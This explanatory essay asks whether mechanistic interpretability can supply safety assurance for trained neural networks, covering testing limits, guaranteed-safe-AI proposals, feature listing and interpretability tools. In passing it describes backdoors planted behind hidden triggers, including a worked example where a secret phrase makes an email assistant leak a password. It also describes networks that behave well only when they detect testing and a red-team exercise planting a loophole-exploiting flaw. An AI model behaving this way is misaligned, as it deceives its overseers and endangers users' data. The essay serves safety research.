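# Can Mechanistic Interpretability Meet the Demand for Safety Assurance in AI?

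## What does safety assurance ask for, and why is it hard to give for a trained network?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and computations that produce it. Much of the work is motivated by safety, and one of the larger hopes is that it will help provide safety assurance, which means justified confidence, backed by evidence others can check, that the risk from a system is acceptably low. Makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants must provide such assurance before anyone may use what they build. Several computer scientists argue that makers of powerful AI systems should have to do the same. Some of them doubt that this is possible for a neural network, because nobody designed its inner workings and testing alone cannot show that it almost never fails.

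### What training produces

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. Text or an image enters as numbers and passes through a series of layers, each made of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each input x by a learned number w, called a weight, adds up the results and one more learned number b, and applies a fixed function f to the total, often one that turns negative totals into zero. Its output is therefore f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The weights stay fixed after training, but the neurons' outputs, called activations, change with every input. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, uses billions of weights or more to score the possible continuations of a text.

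The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with more examples an enormous number of times. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The developers choose the layout of the layers, the examples, the measure of error and the rule for adjusting the weights, but they do not choose the final weights or the computation that those weights carry out.

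The developers of a trained network can read every weight and repeat every multiplication. But they can't say what an individual weight is for, as a programmer usually can for a line of code, because nobody chose its value for a purpose. Such reasons are a large part of what a safety assessor wants to see.

### What the engineers of a designed system can offer

Definitions of assurance differ more in wording than in substance. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, defines it as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, operating within its defined scope, will do what it should without unacceptable risk. Because assurance covers a stated use, confidence in a network that sorts mail does not extend to using the same network to read X-rays.

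Developers usually present their grounds as a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case is a type of assurance case, which *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes as claims justified by an argument that rests on evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that anyone who accepts the lower claims must accept the one above, and they admit that this can force a developer to find more evidence. Certification, which comes afterwards, is an authorised body's formal decision that the assurance offered for a system is sufficient.

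For example, engineers might build software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when the pressure gets too high. The requirements specify the pressure at which it must act and how fast. In the design, one part reads the sensors, another compares the readings and discards a faulty one, and a third releases the control rods. Each part has its own requirements, and the engineers argue that if every part meets them, the whole system meets the original requirements. They check the code against the design. They also trace each piece of code back to the requirement that explains its presence, because code without one may do something nobody asked for.

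Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe this kind of checking from requirements to implementation, and say it requires near-complete understanding of how the critical components behave. We can call this "design-level understanding", which means knowing what each part does, how the parts interact and why the whole meets its requirements. Engineers do not get it automatically, even with systems they design. Johnson and Butler, writing at NASA, argue in *Design for Validation* that mathematical verification is tractable only when the designers have planned for it, for instance by limiting the number of components whose interactions matter. Ordinary training includes no such planning. It rewards a network for low error, whether or not anyone could understand how the network achieves it.

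Assessors also work with numerical targets. The best known, from civil aviation, is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) lists similar targets, including a failure probability below 10⁻¹² per hour for a processor used in urban trains. The aviation target is reasonable given how much a fleet flies. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets the target still has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

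As Littlewood and Strigini note, the aviation figure leaves out software faults. Regulators apply it to physical breakdown and deal with software mainly by asking for evidence that the developers have avoided design errors. That evidence also has limits. Johnson and Butler report that a regulator admitted the Airbus A320's software was not fully verifiable. Developers of conventional aircraft software therefore provide an account of its design that experts can assess, rather than a measured failure rate of one in a billion. No such account exists for a trained network, so its assurance depends mostly on testing.

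### How far testing can go

Suppose an assessor can run a system but knows nothing about its insides. Each trial fails with some unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, set that chance equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

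Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support the claim that the system fails less than about once in a hundred trials. By the same rule, supporting a rate of one failure per billion hours requires about three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single machine. One failure during testing raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Two papers from 1993 made this argument for ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight-control system with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. Testing a single copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average. With ten copies running at once, which they thought was about as many as budgets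 would allow, the first failure would take 114,000 years on average, and with ten thousand copies it would take 114 years.

They also asked whether debugging could provide a shortcut. Engineers can record how a program's failure rate falls as they remove bugs, fit a curve and extrapolate. In one program, the failure probability per input had dropped from 98 per cent to under 0.08 per cent by the sixth entry in the record. But a system that handles ten inputs a second needs a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the target. Even if the fitted trend continued to that level, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take around 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so badly because bugs that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems,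 about a third of the faults had each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that if observers start with no knowledge of a system and watch it run for t hours without failure, they should give it even odds of running for another t hours. A thousand hours without failure would justify an even bet on a thousand more, but not on anything close to a billion. To be confident of extreme reliability after a test of practical length, the observers must have been nearly that confident before it began, and they need a scientific basis for that initial confidence.

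Older branches of engineering have such a basis. Builders rely on well-understood theory, add margins for loads heavier than any they expect, keep designs simple and change a trusted design only a little at a time. Conventional software already benefits less from these habits, because a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a very similar one, whereas a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. A good track record does not help much either. On Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, a development method that has succeeded in all n projects so far has an expected (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding in the next, so ten successes in a row still leave a one in twelve chance of failure.

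Neural networks are easy to copy, and a million copies running in parallel would complete three billion hours of testing in about four months. Butler and Finelli conceded that a system could reach the extreme range in a feasible period if it receives inputs rarely and engineers can test it much faster than real time. The time required is probably the weakest part of the case against testing an AI system, and the assumptions behind the formula are a bigger obstacle.

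Someone has to decide whether each trial was a failure. Butler and Finelli observed that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Checking a chatbot's advice is much harder still. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts outside the conversation. Running a million copies of the chatbot also produces a million times as much output to judge.

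The trials must also resemble real use. The 3/n bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and testing more copies does not extend it to other kinds of input. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without an intervention. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, but this may no longer hold once other motorists learn that the car always yields and start driving more aggressively around it.

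Attackers break the assumption that inputs are drawn at random, because they search for one that works. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also plant a backdoor, activated by a hidden trigger, that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Dalrymple and colleagues also worry about a network that behaves well in tests because its inputs reveal that it is being tested. A longer record of passed tests would then be no evidence about how that network behaves in use.

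### The demand as its proponents make it

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued publicly for assurance more often than most. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he said that the whole field, not only its safety specialists, would have to become "much more like aviation, and nuclear power". In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he put the acceptable risk between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year. The aviation figure is a rate per hour, so the stricter end of Russell's range is almost 9,000 times as demanding. Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that Russell also describes today's systems as "grown" instead of designed, and thinks developers should have to show that the risk lies below a set threshold.

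Russell's basic complaint about neural networks is that people don't understand how they work. In *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Chambers (2024) reports that Russell asked a meeting in Paris in July 2024 how anyone could keep a system from taking some action without "the faintest idea" of how it produces that action, and answered, "I don't know." Russell's own research takes a different approach from analyzing trained networks. AI2050's *Community Perspective*, a profile from the foundation that funds the research, quotes its aim as "well-founded, interpretable, and provably safe" general-purpose AI, with probabilistic programming as the main tool. Such programs state their assumptions and uncertainties explicitly, so they are interpretable from the start.

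Russell also contributed to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which states the demand most exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues want a quantitative guarantee, a justified numerical bound on how often, or on which inputs, a system can fail. They compare AI today with bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the figure below 0.4 per cent. They argue that developers should have to produce the guarantee for systems above some level of risk or capability.

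Their proposal has three components. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's outputs change its surroundings. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a machine that makes DNA to order, the specification would forbid sequences useful for building pathogens, the world model would relate molecular structure to disease, and the verifier would check that the risk from each approved sequence stays below a conservative bound.

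The guarantee may be a proof that covers all inputs, or a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation. If neither is available, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimate of such a limit that converges on the right answer as computing time increases. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and an automated search for inputs that cause failures is level 4. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can measure what fraction of the space of possibilities it has covered.

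Even a proof is only as reliable as the world model it assumes. If the model has a one in a million chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers a million steps guarantees good behaviour with a probability of only about 37 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini had made the same point about conventional software, noting that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and that the real product may differ from this description.

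Mechanistic interpretability mostly studies features and circuits. A feature is something a network represents internally about its input or its computation, such as whether a text is in French. A circuit is a set of connected internal components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

Dalrymple and colleagues find several uses for knowledge of this kind, but their programme does not depend on it. They write that a guarantee can hold even if the AI system remains uninterpretable. People also don't need to understand a machine-made proof, as long as they trust the short program that checks it. In principle, a developer could have either understanding or a guarantee without the other.

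One use they suggest for interpretability is tightening the bounds that come from testing. If two redundant components each fail at most once in n times, and fail independently, both fail together at most once in n² times, so two mediocre components can make a very reliable system. Interpretability might allow similar reasoning about a single network by splitting it into parts. The argument depends on independent failures, which software engineers of the 1990s had hoped to get by having separate teams write programs. But Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which such programs failed together far more often than independence would predict, in part because some inputs are hard for everyone. Parts of one network, trained together on the same data, seem even less likely to fail independently.

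Another use of interpretability is to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that a verifier can check. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this as one route to guaranteed safety, with the caveat that it will suit some skills better than others. For example, a physicist can write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one he or she uses to recognise a parent's face. Jaburi's *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk in the guaranteed-safety programme's seminar series, was about using explanations of a network to construct proofs about it.

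Dalrymple and colleagues allow that one might skip the separate world model, extract a network's whole decision procedure in readable form and prove it safe directly. They suspect this would often be harder, because a readable model of the world may be much easier to obtain than a readable version of a skilled agent. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but a procedure for playing well is much longer. They leave it to experiment to settle which approach is harder. Overall, they conclude that interpretability is useful but provides weaker assurances than formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set.

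Bloomfield and Rushby come from the older tradition of dependable computing. In their 2024 report, they judge that interpretability research still falls short of what assurance needs, and they call guaranteed safe AI speculative. They regard near-complete understanding of a learned component as infeasible, so they prefer to trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that can block dangerous actions. Some of them would be conventionally engineered and highly assured. Their 2025 position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, puts "safe use of AI" ahead of "safe AI".

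This advice is sensible when the danger is easy to recognise. For example, a simple device can cut the power to a robot arm that leaves its permitted area. But Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards need to perceive their surroundings. The guard on a self-driving car has to detect other vehicles, and the usual way to build such a detector is to train another neural network.

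## How is reverse-engineering a network supposed to meet the demand?

If even a safety guard may have to be a neural network, someone will have to judge whether a neural network is safe. Stuart Russell would prefer to build a different kind of AI. Another option is to keep the trained network and try to work out its design, which nobody wrote down beforehand. We can call this the within-paradigm reply, since it is meant to meet the demand for assurance without giving up deep learning.

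Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was one of the first to attempt this systematically, at Google and later at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits Olah with saying that AI systems "are grown more than they are built". Russell describes them similarly, but Olah takes this as a reason to study networks as biologists study organisms.

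### The argument

Advocates rarely set out the whole reply, but it seems to need five premises:

1. An assessor needs design-level understanding of a system in order to certify it.
2. Training leaves a structure in the network that can play the part of a design.
3. People, or tools they trust, can recover this structure faithfully and completely enough.
4. The recovered structure supports the safety claims that the assessor needs.
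5. Researchers can finish this work before developers deploy the systems in question.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the network computes, and complete to the degree that it covers everything that contributes to the behaviour being explained.

The premise that assessors need understanding is a reason to attempt reverse-engineering. If it is false, assessors may be able to certify a network on other grounds, but reverse-engineering could still work. It can work only if the other four premises are all true. Someone who gives each of the four an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, should give the whole set about 41 per cent. A well-explained circuit is mainly evidence that networks contain recoverable structure, so by itself it supports only a small part of the argument.

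### The comparison with decompiling

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, compared reverse-engineering a network to recovering a program's source code on the podcast AXRP in 2023. Programmers write source code with readable names such as "pressure" and "limit". A compiler then turns it into machine instructions and usually drops the names. In software for a nuclear reactor, "if the pressure is above the limit, release the rods" might become "compare the number at address 4012 with the number at address 4016, and if it is larger, jump to instruction 880". An analyst who has only the compiled version can run it, notice that the number at address 4012 follows the pressure sensor, and label it "pressure". After enough steps like this, the analyst has readable code.

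An interpretability researcher is in a similar position. The weights correspond to the instructions and the activations to the contents of memory. A feature is like a variable, and a circuit like a routine. The researcher can see every number, stop the computation anywhere, change a value and run it again. Neuroscientists can do very little of this with a brain. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) give this difference as one reason to be more optimistic about understanding networks than brains.

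But compiled code usually comes from readable source code, whereas a network never had a readable version. The shortest accurate description of it might be too long for anyone to follow. The analyst also knows the basic pieces of a program, because the chip's manual defines every instruction. Researchers have to discover the pieces of a network, and single neurons often turn out to be the wrong ones. Finally, the analyst can recompile the recovered code and compare the result with the original, but most explanations of networks are too imprecise to run.

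Training may also leave behind parts that no longer do anything useful. Nanda expected networks to contain something like vestigial organs, parts that help early in training until a better algorithm replaces them, though he knew of no concrete example at the time. An assessor could not trace such a part to any requirement and would have to work out whether it was a harmless leftover or a backdoor.

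Even perfect decompiling would give the assessor only source code. Programmers still overlook bugs in their own source code, and they need an argument that the code meets its requirements.

### What would test the premises

Kästner and Crook argue that assessors need to understand the system. Testing can't cover every input, and an explanation of one output is little help in predicting how the network will behave in a new situation. They conclude that safety requires a functional understanding of the whole system, meaning knowledge of how its parts work together to produce its behaviour.

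Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. They say ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this weakness. A simpler explanation method could highlight the label as the part of the image that mattered, but couldn't explain why the label outweighed the apple. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the failure easy to explain and to predict for other labels. An airport weapons scanner with the same weakness would be dangerous.

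CLIP is good evidence that understanding helps people foresee failures. Whether certification *requires* understanding depends on what certifying bodies accept. Regulators approve some drugs based on clinical trials even though nobody knows exactly how the drugs work. Trials with a few thousand patients can reveal common side effects, but they can't support a claim of one failure in a billion. The need for understanding therefore seems to depend on how rare failures have to be.

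Kästner and Crook's best evidence for a design-like structure comes from Olah's team, which studied how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. The team found a circuit of about 50,000 weights across five early layers. Its first neurons respond to simple striped patterns, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the last ones combine those into curves. A team member then used this description to set the weights of a new circuit by hand. The new circuit responded to test images much as the original did, which would have been unlikely if the description were badly wrong.

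So at least one part of one network works in a way that an engineer could have planned. But the team chose a part that looked promising, in a network much simpler than a modern language model. A stricter test would be to pick parts at random, or those that matter most for safety, and count how many can be described much more briefly than by listing their weights. Kästner and Crook accept that networks may differ in how well they can be divided into components, and say that the only way to find out is to make serious attempts.

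One team can test whether researchers can recover the structure by planting a flaw in a network and asking other teams to find it. Amodei reports that in an Anthropic exercise, a "red team" gave a model a problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" worked out what was wrong, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise is a weaker test of completeness, because the blue teams knew there was something to find. A harder version would include models with no planted flaw and models with several, and make the teams decide when they had found everything.

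Critics also doubt that anyone could understand a model as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Kästner and Crook answer that researchers don't have to examine each weight, because the same patterns recur many times and software can do part of the searching. They add that an abstract description is sometimes enough. It is enough for many purposes, but it leaves out details, and a rare failure may depend on one of them.

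Researchers could separately test whether the recovered structure supports a safety claim by deriving a claim from their explanation, publishing it and inviting others to find an input that violates it. Kästner and Crook concede that mechanistic understanding will not allow precise predictions of everything a model does in a particular social setting. For instance, someone could understand every circuit in a chatbot and still not know what a particular user will do with its advice.

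### Four strengths of claim

People who say they "understand" a network may be making claims of very different strength. Suppose a bank uses a chatbot that can look up account balances. The table gives four claims an assessor might hear about it.

| Type of claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one output | In this conversation, the chatbot revealed a balance because it mistook the caller for the account holder. | Researchers correct the mistaken identity inside the network, and the output stays the same. |
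| Explaining one behaviour | The chatbot decides whether to reveal a balance by comparing the caller's login with the account. | In some conversations, something else decides the outcome. |
| Ruling out a kind of behaviour | The chatbot never reveals a balance to anyone except the account holder. | One counterexample. |
| Bounding the failure rate | The chatbot reveals a balance to the wrong person in fewer than one conversation in ten million. | Failures occur more often than this in the kind of use that the claim covers. |

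Amodei describes an explanation of a single output. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Dallas, which activates one for Texas, and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". To explain the behaviour in general, researchers would have to show that the model goes through the same steps for other cities. The curve circuit is an explanation of this general kind.

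Explaining individual outputs can't show that a behaviour never happens. The bank could correctly explain a thousand conversations, and the next one could still work differently. Even if the bank correctly explained how the chatbot normally checks identity, the chatbot could have a second route, perhaps one used only when the caller writes in an unusual language. To rule out the behaviour, the bank would need to know that its explanation covers every route.

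A failure rate also depends on facts outside the network. Even if researchers discovered exactly which messages make the chatbot fail, they would still need to know how often customers send them. The exception is a failure that no input can cause, because its rate is zero whatever customers type.

### Listing every feature

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "enumerative safety", a possible way to rule out kinds of behaviour by listing every feature in a network and then making statements that hold for all of them. With a complete list, assessors would not have to guess which dangers to look for.

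Many networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap, which is called superposition. This means that a list of neurons isn't enough to show what a network represents. Suppose French text activates neuron 1, chess activates neuron 2, and a recipe activates both. Someone who sees both neurons active can't tell whether the text is a recipe or a French article about chess. This ambiguity causes few errors if French articles about chess are rare. Anthropic researchers trained tiny networks with five neurons on data with ten features. When the features were common, the networks represented only five of them, each with its own neuron. When each feature was present at most 4 per cent of the time, the networks represented all ten, each with a pair of neurons.

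Suppose that researchers have overcome this problem for a small network inside an email assistant, which decides whether to send a message. They list four features, each with a value between 0 and 1:

- A: the recipient is outside the company
- P: the message contains a password
- U: the user has approved the message
- D: the message describes a deception

They also find that the network computes G = max(0, A + P − 1), then computes a score s = 1 + U − 3G, and sends the message if s is above zero.

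If A and P both equal 1, G is 1 and s is U − 2, which is always negative. An assessor could conclude that the assistant never sends a message outside the company when it fully recognises both the password and the outside recipient, even if the user has approved the message. The assessor could also conclude that D has no effect on the decision, since it does not appear in the formula.

A feature for deception is not enough reason to reject this network, since an assistant needs one to recognise scams. The Anthropic researchers made the same point and suggested it would be useful to establish that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. To do that, we would need to know how the features are connected as well as which features the network has.

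The assistant could still leak a password in several ways. If the network only partly recognises the situation, so that A and P are both 0.6, then G is 0.2 and s is at least 0.4, and the message goes out. If the password is in a photograph that the network can't read, P stays at 0 and the message also goes out. The assistant might also send half of the password in one message and half in the next, so that neither half activates P. The formula describes how the network handles its own features, and an assessor has to check separately how well those features match the world.

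Overlooking a feature would be even worse. Suppose the researchers missed a feature T, which responds to a secret phrase and adds 3T to the score. When T is 1, it cancels the effect of G, and the assistant sends the password. The researchers have found four of the five features, but their conclusion about passwords is still false because it depended on having found all of them.

By Amodei's estimate, real lists of features were far from complete in 2025. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, the list covered at most about 3 per cent of Sonnet's features.

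Developers already claim that certain dangers are absent, but they support these claims in other ways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers. Misalignment here means harmful tendencies that the developers did not intend. The report bases this conclusion on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how Anthropic trained the models, and an assessment of their alignment. The conclusion is a judgement of probability based on several kinds of evidence, which is much weaker than a statement about every feature.

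### Scans, audits and the deadline

Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up with a high probability of finding problems such as tendencies to deceive or seek power and vulnerabilities to attack. Developers would scan a model, train it further to correct any problems, and scan it again. Like a medical scan, this could be very useful even if it were incomplete.

We can estimate how much a clean scan would reduce the risk. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden problem, and the scan finds 90 per cent of such problems and never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 models, 100 have a problem. The scan misses 10 of these and clears the 900 healthy models, so the chance that a model with a clean scan has a hidden problem is 10 in 910, or about 1.1 per cent. That is a ninefold improvement, but still far from the one in 100 million per year that Russell asks for, although many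 hidden problems would never cause a catastrophe.

Amodei thought it too early for governments to mandate such scans, because nobody could yet say what the law should require. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), a position paper from the company Lexsi Labs, proposes a more ambitious role for interpretability, as the evidence behind audits, certificates and insurance. Permanent logs would link each of a model's decisions to the circuits behind it. Certifying bodies would repeat standard experiments on every new version to confirm that its circuits work as before, and insurers would examine how robust the safety-critical circuits are.

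In one example from Sengupta and colleagues, an auditor checks that a circuit for detecting bias activates properly for every demographic group. This would be useful evidence about the circuit, but the auditor would also need to know that nothing else in the model counteracts the circuit's effect on the decision. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that several explanations may fit the same behaviour, that current tools don't scale to the most advanced models, and that persuasive but false explanations could give auditors unwarranted confidence. Their proposal describes what certification could look like if researchers solved these problems.

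How soon researchers would have to solve them depends on when developers deploy the systems. On AXRP, Nanda said it would be reasonably useful if a large team could spend two years looking for misalignment in a single system, and more useful if someone could get a reasonable idea in a day of whether it was deceptive. Kästner and Crook hope that findings about one model will carry over to others, which would save time. They also suggest that a requirement that takes a long time to meet could have advantages, since it would give political institutions time to react. In that case, developers would postpone deployment until the work was done.

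Amodei bet in 2025 that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On these forecasts, the tools could arrive years too late. He therefore called for more research, and for export controls on chips to China so that the United States could use part of its lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. He also said Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

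The company's current public safety roadmap does not include this target. In the May 2026 version, Anthropic had a more modest goal of including interpretability findings in its alignment assessments by 1 October. On 19 October, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of these assessments and featured in all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. It also retired "in its current form" the broader alignment goal that included this one, while it considered which goals would be most effective.

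The research has also changed direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks, but now gives more attention to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss that reasoning. Another is that Anthropic needs to find out why its models have misbehaved in real incidents. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

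## How do researchers find a mechanism and test that it is real?

Researchers who hope to understand a whole network and those who only want to check it for one danger use mostly the same tools. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. Single neurons are often the wrong parts, so much of the work goes into finding better ones.

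### Inside a transformer

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running sum to which every later layer adds something. The layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by a layer of ordinary neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). After L pairs, the residual stream is

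h_L = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L),

where h₀ is the starting vector and each other term is the vector that one layer adds. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can work out roughly how much each layer contributed directly to the score of a particular word. The indirect contributions are harder to trace, since every layer also changes what later layers receive.

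Attention layers move information between tokens. Each contains several attention heads, and each head computes three vectors at every position: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that position t gives to position s is

exp(q_t · k_s / √m) / Σ_r exp(q_t · k_r / √m),

where m is the length of the query vector and the sum runs over all the positions that t can draw on. A good match between query and key therefore produces a large weight. The head averages the values using these weights and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream at position t. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It computes W₂f(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and f is the fixed function that each neuron applies.

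Barez and colleagues describe a simple two-head circuit that needs both heads to work. Given the text "A B C A B", many models predict "C", because "C" followed "B" earlier. An early head writes into each position which token came just before it, so the position of "C" carries the information "after B". At the second "B", a later head locates the position marked "after B", which holds "C", and raises the score of "C".

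### Finding features

To test whether a layer represents a property of a text, such as being in French, researchers can train a small classifier called a probe. They run the network on labelled texts, record the layer's activations h, and fit the probe to predict the label from w · h + b, where w and b are learned. If the probe is accurate on new texts, the activations contain information about the language. However, a complicated probe may itself do much of the computation needed to predict the label. To check for this, researchers can train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does almost as well, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence that the layer represents the property.

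A probe only finds properties that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a few active features drawn from a large learned dictionary. It has two steps:

z = f(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz

Here h is the activation vector, and z lists how strongly each feature is active. W and b are learned weights and constants, and f turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, and ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h. The list z is several times longer than h, so the dictionary has room for more features than the layer has neurons. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise the average, over many activations, of

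‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a positive number λ that the researchers choose. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Researchers usually fix the length of each column of D at 1. Otherwise, training could shrink every feature strength and lengthen the columns to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without using fewer features.

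The penalty also shrinks the strengths of the features it keeps. If a single feature has a true strength of 1, training minimises (1 − z)² + λz, where z is the estimated strength and λ is the weight of the penalty. The best value of z is 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the estimate is 0.9. Some newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

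The features come without names, so researchers, or language models they use, look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describe what these have in common. The description can be wrong, and an assessor who relies on it can miss cases where the feature behaves differently. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" but stays inactive on the word "short", because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead.

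### From features to circuits

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network, but it doesn't explain how a layer produced them. A transcoder is similar, except that it takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output. Each of its features therefore describes a small step of computation, in which something in the input activates the feature and the feature then adds a fixed vector to the output. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also add to the outputs of later MLP layers, so the description of the network doesn't have to repeat the same concept at every layer.

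Researchers can replace all of a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder and leave the attention layers unchanged. The result, called a replacement model, is a more readable network that imitates part of the original. According to Barez and colleagues, though, the replacement for one 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on only about half of the prompts. This method can also take a lot of compute, since the number of weights in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers.

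For a single prompt, researchers can make the match exact. They freeze the attention weights and the factors that rescale the residual stream between layers at their values in the original model, then add a correction at each layer for the transcoder's error. Because this procedure guarantees an exact match, the match is not evidence that the features are right. Nobody has explained the part of the computation that the corrections supply, either.

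With these quantities frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product. If a feature has strength 2 and each unit adds 0.3 to a later feature's input, the connection between them has weight 0.6. An attribution graph shows the active features and these connections, usually after researchers remove the weak ones and group similar features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In Amodei's example, a graph could show the path from "Dallas" to "Austin". It would cover only that prompt, and it would not explain why the model attended to those words, because it would take the attention weights as given.

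### The Jacobian lens

A quicker way to inspect an intermediate state is to translate it into words. The logit lens, from 2020, applies the unembedding directly to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. It works fairly well near the end of a network and badly near the beginning, where a concept may correspond to a different direction than it does in the final layers.

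In July 2026, Anthropic published a more careful version called the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Imagine making a tiny change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The change spreads through the later layers and alters the final residual stream at position t and at the positions after it. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in the final vector changes for each number in the original one. The lens averages these matrices over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

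J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t.

To read a state h_ℓ, researchers compute softmax(U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)), where U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The result ranks the words that this state tends to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one context.

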